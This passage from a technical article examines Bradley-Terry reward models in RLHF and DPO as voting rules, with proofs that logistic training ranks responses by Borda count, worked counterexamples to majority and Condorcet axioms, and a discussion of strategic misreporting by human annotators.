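# Bradley-Terry preference models as voting rules when annotators disagree

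## Pairwise preference training and the vocabulary of voting

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use human judgement to shape its behaviour. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. The usual method turns these choices into one score per response, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. People often disagree about which response is better, but the procedure for fitting the scores usually receives no information about who chose what. It settles disagreements by a fixed rule, much as an election turns conflicting ballots into one result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda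 count, a voting method from the eighteenth century.

### From comparisons to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they judge better. Some projects collect rankings of several responses and convert them into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Either way, each entry in the data set contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. In voting theory, alternatives are the items that people compare. Here, an alternative is usually a response to one fixed prompt.

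The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each alternative a has a score r(a), its reward, and that a beats b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each alternative a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 2.2 gives the leader a 90% chance, and a lead of 4.4 gives about 99%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

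Logistic preference training fits scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each entry with winner w and loser l adds log(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))) to the loss, and training minimizes the total. If a scores 2.2 higher than b, a label preferring a adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a label preferring b adds about 2.30. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the prompt and the response. Theorists often begin with an unrestricted reward, which can give each alternative any score independently of the others.

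With two alternatives, the fit is exact. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b, the loss is smallest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.7, which puts r(a) about 0.85 above r(b). With more alternatives, there are fewer independent score differences than preference rates to fit. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own preference rate P(a≻b), the share of the annotator population that prefers a to b, but ten scores supply only nine independent differences. If the 45 rates follow a Bradley-Terry model, nine differences reproduce them all. Otherwise, the fit has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and how it weighs those errors determines whose preferences prevail.

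Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores in a second stage. The developer treats the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses, and searches for the policy that maximises

average reward under π − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Responses with higher rewards therefore gain the most relative to their original probability. When β is small, even a narrow gap in reward can shift a lot of probability, and Halpern and colleagues point out that minor aggregation errors can grow at this stage.

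Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), up to a constant that is the same for every response. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the logistic loss, so the reward induced by the policy is governed by the same loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore treats DPO and RLHF as equivalent, assuming a policy flexible enough to take any distribution over responses.

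### Hidden context

A single score per response makes sense if the reward model's input includes everything that affects the label, but it seldom does. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the input, and they describe four sources of it.

Annotators differ, and the training data pool their answers anonymously. In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a United States aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less, which does great harm to the few who need it. Labelling criteria can also differ within one data set. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another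 they chose the less harmful one. A model trained on both parts does not learn which criterion applied to which pair. Answers can also depend on circumstances that the system does not observe, such as the day of the week. Judgement is also noisy, so a person with a stable opinion of each response may still misjudge it by a random amount on a given occasion.

The formal treatment is the same for all four. The variable z is the hidden context, and u(a, z) is the utility of alternative a in that context. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume the annotator always chooses the alternative with the higher utility and breaks ties with a coin toss, so apart from ties, all the randomness in the labels comes from z. Gölz and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues instead assume each annotator chooses at random according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. This difference affects some later results, but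 in both set-ups unlimited anonymous comparisons reveal only the preference rates P(a≻b), not who holds which preference.

Even if each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, the population as a whole need not follow one, whether with the annotators' average scores or any others. For example, it does not when half the annotators give alternatives a, b and c the scores 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 2.2 and 0.

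| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with scores 4.4, 2.2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Annotators with scores 0, 2.2, 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whole population | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two population rates | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No set of three Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the population's preferences among a, b and c. The population splits evenly between a and b, so the model must give them the same score, which means they must do equally well against c. But b beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 74% of the time.

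The test used in the last row applies generally. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) expresses this relation as a formula for computing any one of the three win rates from the other two. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models does not generally satisfy the relation because σ is nonlinear, so the average of several logistic probabilities is generally not the logistic probability of the average gap.

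Shirali and colleagues prove the point with an equivalent test. They multiply the win rates around a loop of three alternatives in each direction, and under Bradley-Terry the two products must be equal. For two annotators with scores (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), the products are about 0.048 and 0.049. The violation is slight, but it occurs even though the annotators rank the alternatives identically and differ only in how strongly they favour the third.

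### Noise or legitimate difference

Whether this failure matters depends on what the scores are for. One interpretation treats training as estimating each response's true quality. On this view, annotators perceive quality imperfectly, and their conflicting labels are errors that cancel out as the data grow. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that this requires every annotator to add a personal bias to a shared utility, with the difference between the biases on any two responses following a standard logistic distribution. Disagreement then measures how close two responses are in quality. A 50–50 split means that they are equally good, and a 90–10 split means that one is clearly better.

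That is a reasonable account of many tasks. If annotators are checking arithmetic, the minority that prefers the wrong answer has probably made a mistake. The account is much less convincing when people want different things from a response, such as a blunt or a gentle reply, or more or less caution about a medical question. An even split can then hide strong feeling on both sides. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), by Dumoulin and colleagues, gives a toy case of two annotators with strong, opposed preferences. Their pooled choices are near 50% over large regions, and a model that assumes a single annotator fails to capture what either of them favours.

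Halpern and colleagues observe that a population indifferent between two responses produces the same win rate as one divided into two equal and passionate camps. With one anonymous comparison per annotator, the labels cannot distinguish these cases. Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowledge of the task or richer data about the annotators.

If the differences are legitimate, training aggregates many people's preferences into one collective ranking. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility function of a "mythical user", who need not resemble anyone in the population. More data will make the reward more stable, but there is no true score for it to approach. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the procedure treats conflicting preferences acceptably. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions, have long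 studied such questions. The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Conitzer and colleagues, argues that social choice theory should also inform decisions about which people give feedback and what kind of feedback developers collect.

### Where the analogy with elections breaks down

Elections and preference training differ in ways that limit what preference training can borrow from voting theory. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and the standard theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the alternatives are the infinitely many possible prompt-response pairs. Each annotator sees a few, each response reaches a few annotators, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the system.

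Voting and reward modelling also differ in their output. An election selects a winner or a short list of winners, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. The electoral equivalent would be predicting how much the public would like a candidate who had not yet entered politics. Researchers therefore usually judge reward models by how accurately they generalise, a standard with no counterpart in ordinary voting theory. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward is only an intermediate product. Users interact with the policy, and a reward with good properties does not guarantee a policy with those properties.

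Dai and Fleisig conclude that some axioms, the formal requirements that theorists place on voting rules, need rewriting for this setting and that others may not apply. For example, they restate unanimity and Condorcet consistency as conditions on score differences that exceed a margin, covering unseen alternatives and voters. Their version of Condorcet consistency uses the population's average utility difference rather than a majority count, so a small group with intense preferences can reverse the average without changing which option the majority prefers. They also see no clear way to translate the requirement that a majority's first choice should win, since the aim is no longer to pick a single winner.

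Some researchers consider strategic voting, meaning false reports made to influence the result, less pressing when there are so many alternatives and the output is a scoring function. Siththaranjan and colleagues take it more seriously because the Borda count is known to reward misreporting. Both positions can be right, since an incentive to misreport may exist even where one annotator has little power to affect the outcome. That power presumably grows when only a handful of people label a sensitive topic.

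Most theorems that link Bradley-Terry training to voting avoid the problem of generalisation by fixing one prompt and a finite set of responses. Within that set, the rewards rank the responses, and the voting axioms, including those about majorities, have a definite meaning. The theorems describe how training aggregates preferences, but how it extrapolates to new responses needs separate study.

### Voting rules and axioms

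The Borda count ranks each alternative a by its Borda score, which is the average of P(a≻b) over the alternatives b it is compared with. This is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to a randomly chosen rival. A large win in one comparison can therefore offset a narrow loss in another. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by how many pairwise majority contests they win, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one.

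A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. There may not be one. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but combining them produces two-to-one majorities that form a Condorcet cycle. No assignment of rewards agrees with all three majorities, because a would need a higher reward than b, b a higher reward than c, and c a higher reward than a. All three alternatives tie under both the Borda count and the Copeland rule, each with a Borda score of one half and one majority win. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single person may also produce cycles when different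 attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, length might decide one pair and tone the next.

The axioms state what a ranking should do when the preferences have a particular pattern.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality, or unanimity | If every annotator prefers a to b, the output ranks a above b. |
| Majority consistency | If more than half the annotators rank an alternative first, the output ranks it first. |
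| Condorcet winner criterion | If there is a Condorcet winner, the output ranks it first. |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the output is that ranking. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding or removing a third alternative does not change the order of a and b. |
| Robustness to clones | Adding a near-duplicate of an alternative, such as a paraphrase, gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the existing rewards. |

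Any rule that meets the Condorcet winner criterion is also majority consistent, because an alternative that more than half the annotators rank first must beat every rival by majority. How much each axiom matters depends on the application. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued in 1992 that the Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might call for majority rule. A rule that suits the choice between two explanations of a mathematics problem may be wrong for deciding how a model should discuss a conspiracy theory.

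## Proof that logistic training ranks by Borda score

With unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward, logistic preference training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, even if the annotators' choices do not follow a Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues' proof is shorter than Siththaranjan and colleagues' and also allows some responses to be compared more often than others. The two proofs can be combined into one statement.

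### The theorem and its conditions

Fix one prompt and a finite set of alternatives. The theorem has four conditions.

1. The developer knows the preference rate P(a≻b) for every pair. The two rates for a pair add up to one, with ties split equally.
2. Both alternatives in each comparison come independently from the same distribution D, which gives every alternative a positive probability.
3. The reward is unrestricted.
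4. Either the loss has a minimiser with finite rewards, or the developer adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ_a D(a) r(a)², with λ > 0.

Under the first two conditions, the average loss and the Borda score are

L(r) = −Σ_{a,b} D(a) D(b) P(a≻b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

B(a) = Σ_b D(b) P(a≻b).

**Theorem.** If r minimises the loss, with or without the penalty, then r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b).

The conditions do not restrict how individual annotators choose. Annotators may follow fixed rankings or choose at random, and the result holds even if no set of scores can reproduce the population's preference rates.

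Independent draws sometimes pair an alternative with itself, which counts as a tie in the theorem, so P(a≻a) = ½. If D is uniform, these ties move every Borda score towards one half without changing the order. If D is not uniform, leaving them out can change the order. Suppose a, b and c have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The population splits evenly between a and b, while a beats c 80% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time. Then b has the higher Borda score, 0.66 against 0.62. Without the ties, a would average 0.74 and b only 0.68, because a would mostly be compared with the weak alternative c, and b mostly with a.

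*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which concerns rankings of AI models built from pairwise votes, states a version of the theorem for finite data with the same number of votes on every pair. The observed share of wins replaces P(a≻b). The paper warns that the result may fail when the votes are unevenly spread across pairs. Condition 2 covers the uneven case where each pair's frequency is proportional to D(a)D(b), but other ways of sampling pairs need separate theorems.

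### The proof

Consider one pair with reward gap t = r(a) − r(b), and write P for P(a≻b). Apart from the factor D(a)D(b), the pair adds

−P log σ(t) − (1 − P) log σ(−t)

to the loss. The derivative of log σ(t) is σ(−t), so the derivative of this expression with respect to t is

−P σ(−t) + (1 − P) σ(t) = σ(t) − P [σ(t) + σ(−t)] = σ(t) − P.

The last step uses σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. The result is the model's predicted win rate for a minus the actual win rate.

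Raising r(a) widens a's gap over every other alternative by the same amount. The derivative of the whole loss therefore adds up the errors on all of a's pairs:

∂L/∂r(a) = D(a) Σ_b D(b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a≻b)].

At a finite minimiser this derivative is zero for every a. Dividing by D(a), which is positive, gives

Σ_b D(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b D(b) P(a≻b) = B(a).

For each alternative, the model's predicted wins add up to the actual number of wins. The model may be wrong about every pair, but its errors on any one alternative's pairs must sum to zero.

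Let f(t) = Σ_b D(b) σ(t − r(b)), the share of comparisons that an alternative with reward t would win according to the model. The function f is the same for all alternatives, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The equation above gives B(a) = f(r(a)) for every a, so one alternative has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. This proves the theorem for the case without the penalty.

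This argument requires σ to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a variant that replaces σ with a function that may be flat in places, so two alternatives with different scores can have equal predicted win totals. The paper recommends ranking by those totals instead of by the scores.

Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, each pair's contribution to the loss is −Pt − log σ(−t), where the preference rate P appears only in the term −Pt. The sum of these terms over all pairs depends on the preference rates only through the Borda scores. Two populations with the same Borda scores therefore get identical rewards, however much they differ on individual pairs.

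### A worked example

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has three alternatives and three groups of annotators.

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | a, b, c |
| 30% | b, c, a |
| 10% | c, b, a |

The preference rates are P(a≻b) = 0.6, P(a≻c) = 0.6 and P(b≻c) = 0.9. A majority prefers a to each of its rivals, so a is the Condorcet winner. Averaged over the two opponents, the Borda scores are 0.60 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.25 for c. (Siththaranjan and colleagues report 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 because they count each alternative as tied with itself.) By the theorem, logistic training therefore ranks b first.

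Fixing r(a) = 0, the loss is smallest at about r(b) = 0.146 and r(c) = −1.03. These rewards imply the following win rates.

| Pair | Actual rate | Fitted rate | Actual minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.136 |
| b over c | 0.900 | 0.764 | 0.136 |
| c over a | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.136 |

For each of a, b and c, the fitted win rates have the same sum as the actual win rates. For a, the fitted rates against b and c sum to 0.464 + 0.736 = 1.200, and the actual rates sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. For b, the fitted sum is 0.536 + 0.764 = 1.300 and the actual sum is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. For c, the fitted sum is 0.264 + 0.236 = 0.500 and the actual sum is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

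The fitted model thus predicts that b beats a 53.6% of the time, although a wins 60% of those comparisons. More data would not fix this, because the example already uses the exact population rates.

The three errors are equal because each alternative's errors must cancel. The model predicts too few wins for a against b, so it must predict the same number of extra wins for a against c. That leaves c with too few predicted wins against a, which extra wins against b must balance. With three alternatives, the part of the data that the model cannot fit always forms a cycle like this, and it does not affect the fitted rewards. A population with exactly the fitted rates would produce the same three rewards, though most people in it would prefer b to a.

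### Why the loss has to be logistic

The proof depends on the loss as well as on the shape of the predicted probabilities. Suppose a developer uses another decreasing loss ℓ(t), where t is the winner's lead over the loser, and let g(t) = −ℓ′(t). A pair's derivative is then

g(−t) − P [g(t) + g(−t)].

For the logistic loss, g(t) = σ(−t), so the bracket equals 1 for every score gap t. The weight of each pair's error then depends only on D, and the preference rates add up to a Borda score. If the bracket changes with t, the weight of a pair's preference rate also depends on how far apart the fitted scores are.

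The probit model illustrates the difference. It replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and it arises when annotators perceive each response's quality with normally distributed noise. Φ has the same symmetry as σ, since Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = 1, but the derivative of log Φ(t) is not Φ(−t). With φ for the normal density, a pair's derivative comes out as

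[φ(t) / (Φ(t) Φ(−t))] · [Φ(t) − P].

The multiplier in front is about 1.60 at t = 0 and 2.43 at t = 2, so errors on lopsided pairs count for more. The exponential loss, ℓ(t) = e^(−t), has the derivative (e^t + e^(−t)) [σ(2t) − P], whose multiplier rises from 2 at t = 0 to about 7.5 at t = 2. These multipliers can change the ranking unless some set of scores reproduces every preference rate, in which case all the errors are zero.

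In one population, 60% of annotators rank the alternatives a, b, c from best to worst; 20% rank them b, a, c; 18% rank them b, c, a; and 2% rank them c, b, a. So a beats b 60% of the time and c 80% of the time, and b beats c 98% of the time. The Borda scores of a and b are close, at 0.70 and 0.69.

| Loss | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | −0.033 | −2.11 | a |
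| Probit | 0 | 0.016 | −1.22 | b |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.069 | −1.02 | b |

The probit and exponential losses give extra weight to the comparisons with c, where b does better than a. This outweighs a's lead in the direct contest. The gaps are small because the Borda scores are nearly tied. When Borda scores are far apart, the three losses often agree. In the earlier example, the exponential loss also puts b first.

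### When no finite minimiser exists

Condition 4 rules out a common situation. Suppose there are two alternatives and everyone prefers a to b. The loss for the pair is proportional to log(1 + e^(−t)), which keeps falling towards zero as the reward gap t grows. The loss therefore has no minimum, and training indefinitely would push the two rewards apart without limit.

*Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the general condition, which Lester Ford published in 1957. However one divides the alternatives into two non-empty groups, some member of each group must beat some member of the other at least once. An alternative that never loses violates this condition, and its score goes to infinity.

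The gap in rewards can grow without limit when every option in one group always beats every option in another. Unanimity on a single pair need not cause this. If everyone prefers a to b, but b sometimes beats c and c sometimes beats a, the other comparisons keep all the rewards finite. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2015), in *Fraction-like Ratings from Preferential Voting*, describe 60 voters who rank four options a, b, c, d and 40 who rank them b, a, d, c. Every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d, so the gap between the two pairs can grow without limit. When Camps and colleagues convert the scores into shares that sum to one, c and d both get zero, even though 60% of the voters prefer c to d. The Borda count still separates them, at 0.20 and 0.13.

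Such cases are more likely with finite data. If a prompt has only two responses and one label, the loss has no finite minimiser over unrestricted rewards, so something other than the loss must keep the rewards finite. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use graph theory to analyse data sets of this kind, in which some fitted win probabilities reach 0 or 1.

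The quadratic penalty fixes the problem because very large rewards now increase the penalty more than they reduce the logistic loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the penalised loss is strongly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser. With two alternatives drawn equally often and unanimous annotators, the gap between the two rewards is about 1.6 when λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 when λ = 0.01.

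The penalty also sets the additive constant in the rewards so that their D-weighted average is zero. The comparisons alone do not determine this constant, as *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) notes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the loss strictly convex even without the penalty, but that is true only once one reward is fixed.

The ranking survives. With the penalty, the condition for a minimum becomes

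λ r(a) + Σ_b D(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = B(a).

The left side is still a strictly increasing function of r(a), and the function is the same for every alternative, so the last step of the proof still holds. Predicted and actual wins no longer match exactly, because the term λ r(a) pulls the rewards closer together. In the example with the 60%, 30% and 10% groups, λ = 0.1 gives rewards of about 0.197 for a, 0.295 for b and −0.491 for c. b still ranks first, but its lead over a shrinks from 0.146 to 0.098.

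The weights D(a) in the penalty matter when sampling is unequal. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a penalty without weights, which is harmless in their setting because every pair is equally likely. With unequal sampling, the first term above would become λ r(a)/D(a), and the function would differ from one alternative to the next. In the earlier case with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, a strong unweighted penalty leads to a reward of about 0.060/λ for a and only about 0.016/λ for b, although b has the higher Borda score. The penalty shrinks b's reward more because b appears in fewer comparisons. The weighted form appears in a modified loss that Halpern and colleagues describe for handling near-duplicate responses.

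### From chess tournaments to language models

Ernst Zermelo derived the equation that sets predicted wins equal to actual wins in 1929, while working out how to rate players in chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969, and Thomas Jech in 1983. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of these authors assumed that a Bradley-Terry model generates the results.

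Under that assumption, the theorem is reassuring and not very surprising. Each player has a true strength, the true strengths reproduce every win rate, and the fit recovers them. By the theorem, if every pair of players meets equally often, ranking players by number of wins also ranks them by true strength. Since this setting has no conflicting preferences, the theorem can't show whose preferences prevail.

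Later authors dropped the assumption, which changed what the result means. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues with the statement closest to the modern theorem, in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). In 2014, Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal studied the Bradley-Terry estimator on preference rates that need not follow the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that Rajkumar and Agarwal had already explored similar links between preference learning and the Borda count, though without hidden context.

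Camps and colleagues applied Zermelo's method directly to ballots. They concede that ballots violate Zermelo's independence assumption, since one voter's ranking determines several comparisons at once. But they show that the same equations follow without that assumption if the scores are chosen so that each option's expected rank, in a model of whole rankings, equals its average rank among the voters. In their example, 18 committee members rank four budget items. Zermelo's method gives shares of 0.387 to b, 0.303 to a, 0.201 to c and 0.109 to d. The corresponding Borda scores are 0.67, 0.59, 0.46 and 0.28, which give the same ranking, even though a was the first choice of ten members.

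Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023. The mathematics hardly changed, because the proof doesn't depend on where the preference rates come from. They added the interpretation of P(a≻b) as an average over hidden context. Under this interpretation, the equation that Zermelo used to estimate the strength of chess players also describes how training combines people's conflicting preferences.

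### From rewards to policies

The ranking of rewards carries over to the best RLHF policy π*. Relative to the base model π_ref, the probability of each response changes by the factor

π*(a) / π_ref(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the same for every response to the prompt. The right side increases with r(a), and r(a) follows the Borda order. Training therefore multiplies the probability of a response by a larger factor the higher its Borda score is. As in the theorem, this assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum.

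The ratios of the probabilities to the base model's follow the Borda order, but the probabilities themselves may not. Suppose the base model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and take the rewards 0, 0.146 and −1.03 from the worked example.

| Response | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.368 |
| b | 0.200 | 0.276 | 0.632 |
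| c | 0.300 | 0.128 | less than 0.001 |

With β = 1, the probability of b grows by the largest factor, 1.38 compared with 1.19 for a, but a remains the most likely response. With β = 0.1, b becomes more likely than a, and a falls below its original probability, although a majority of annotators prefers a to each alternative. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest Borda score.

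DPO gives the same order, because the theorem applies to the reward its policy induces. Shirali and colleagues prove this by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the policy. At the optimum, the average of σ(β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b))) over the sampled alternatives b equals the Borda score of a. They know of no general formula for the policy that solves these equations, but the ratios π(a)/π_ref(a) must follow the Borda order.

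RLHF and DPO can still produce different policies when the loss has no finite minimiser. In RLHF, a penalty on the reward model keeps the reward gaps finite, and β then limits how far the policy moves. Plain DPO has no such penalty, and β only rescales the induced reward. If every annotator prefers a to b and no other comparisons link them, an unrestricted DPO policy can keep lowering its loss by moving the probability of b towards zero, whatever the value of β.

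## Counterexamples: which voting axioms the Borda ranking violates

Logistic training ranks responses by Borda score, so it shares the Borda count's strengths and weaknesses as a voting rule. The results in this section assume an unrestricted reward and equal sampling of all pairs, so the Borda score of a is the unweighted average of P(a≻b) over all other responses b.

Most of the arguments also give each annotator a fixed ranking of the alternatives. This loses little generality, because an annotator who follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with scores r produces the same preference rates as a suitable crowd with fixed rankings. Each ranking in the crowd starts with an alternative drawn with probability proportional to exp(r), followed by one drawn from the rest in the same way, and so on. Alternative a then comes before b in a share σ(r(a) − r(b)) of the rankings.

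### A majority favourite in second place

The Borda ranking violates three axioms in the worked example, where 60% of annotators rank a > b > c, 30% rank b > c > a, and 10% rank c > b > a.

| Axiom | What it requires here | What training produces |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consistency | a first, because 60% of annotators rank it first | b first |
| Condorcet winner criterion | a first, because 60% prefer it to b and 60% prefer it to c | b first |
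| Pairwise majority consistency | a, b, c, which agrees with all three majorities | b, a, c |

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the same three failures and finds that the Borda count satisfies only one of the paper's four axioms, Pareto optimality.

This population has no Condorcet cycle, so a cycle can't explain the violation. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair ties, some set of rewards agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. Here, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c agree with every majority. A reward model can therefore represent the majority's ranking, but the logistic loss leads to a different one because it depends on the size of each majority.

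Nor does b have to win because its supporters feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues assign utilities to the example as follows.

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

With these utilities, both the majority and the average favour a, yet training still ranks b first.

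### How large a majority has to be

With three alternatives, the Borda scores of a and b are

B(a) = [P(a≻b) + P(a≻c)] / 2,

B(b) = [1 − P(a≻b) + P(b≻c)] / 2.

Subtracting one from the other shows that b scores higher than a exactly when

P(b≻c) − P(a≻c) > 2P(a≻b) − 1.

The right side is a's winning margin over b. The left side is how much better b does than a against c. In the example, the left side is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which exceeds a's margin of 0.2.

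The left side equals the share of annotators who rank the alternatives b, c, a minus the share who rank them a, c, b. Therefore c affects the order of a and b only through annotators who rank it between them. In the example, these are the 30% who rank the alternatives b, c, a.

With more alternatives, a can lose despite a larger majority. Suppose there are m alternatives and a share p of annotators rank a first. Count how many rivals each alternative beats in each ranking. An annotator who ranks a first gives it at least one more win than b, and exactly one more if b comes second. Any other annotator gives b at most m − 1 more wins than a, which happens when b comes first and a last. In the worst case, a's average lead over b is therefore

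p − (1 − p)(m − 1) = mp − (m − 1).

This is positive exactly when p > (m − 1)/m, so only a first-place share above that threshold guarantees that a has the highest Borda score. The threshold is 50% for two alternatives, 67% for three, 75% for four and 89% for nine. In OpenAI's 2022 data collection, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Xiao and colleagues.

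For example, suppose 88% of annotators rank a first and b second among nine responses, and the other 12% rank b first and a last. Then a beats each other response 88% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.88. b beats a only 12% of the time but always beats the other seven responses, so b's score is 7.12/8 = 0.89, and training ranks b first.

A majority favourite can also rank much lower than second. Suppose that 51% of annotators rank a first and 49% rank it last, everyone ranks d below the other seven responses, and those seven are evenly matched. Then a scores 0.51, each of the seven about 0.56, and d about 0.06, so a comes eighth out of nine even though most annotators rank it first.

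### Removing an alternative

If the developer removes c from the three-alternative example, only the comparison between a and b remains, which a wins 60 to 40. Training then puts a ahead of b by about 0.41, whereas with c present it put b ahead by about 0.15. No annotator has changed their mind about a and b, so the ranking violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Alternative c was never close to winning, since its Borda score was only 0.25. A developer who samples one more poor response can therefore change which of two good responses ranks higher.

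Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, a rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can't satisfy both Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives unless one person's ranking always prevails. The Copeland rule therefore violates independence, as the Borda count does. But under any rule that meets the Condorcet winner criterion, a Condorcet winner stays in first place when rivals are removed, because it remains undefeated. Under the Borda count, removing or adding a weak alternative can change the winner.

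### The incentive to misreport

In the running example, a's supporters can get their first choice by lying about c. They honestly rank b second and c third. Suppose that some of them, making up a share s of all annotators, instead rank c above b. This lowers P(b≻c) from 0.9 to 0.9 − s and changes the Borda scores to

B(a) = 0.60, B(b) = 0.65 − s/2, B(c) = 0.25 + s/2.

b loses its lead once s exceeds 10%, which is one in six of a's supporters. They also run no risk of making c the winner. Even if all of them lied, c would score only 0.55, still below a.

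The 10% who rank the alternatives c, b, a can also lie. They prefer b to a, so they could falsely rank b above c. Supporters of a who lie would then have to make up more than 20% of all annotators for a to win. The 30% who rank the alternatives b, c, a can't help b by lying, because they already rank b first and a last.

In pairwise labelling, the annotator lies by choosing c over b when shown both. Since 10% of annotators sincerely prefer c to b, nobody can detect the lie from a single anonymous label. But the annotator needs to know that b is a's main rival, and enough like-minded annotators have to label that pair.

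*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) calculates how often some group of voters can get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings, given three candidates and a large electorate. It treats every division of the voters among the six possible rankings as equally likely (impartial anonymous culture). Such a group exists in 50.2% of cases under the Borda count and 29.2% under plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places. Both percentages assume that no one else responds strategically.

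Another voting rule might reduce strategic misreporting but could not remove it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three alternatives can win, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

### What the ranking still guarantees

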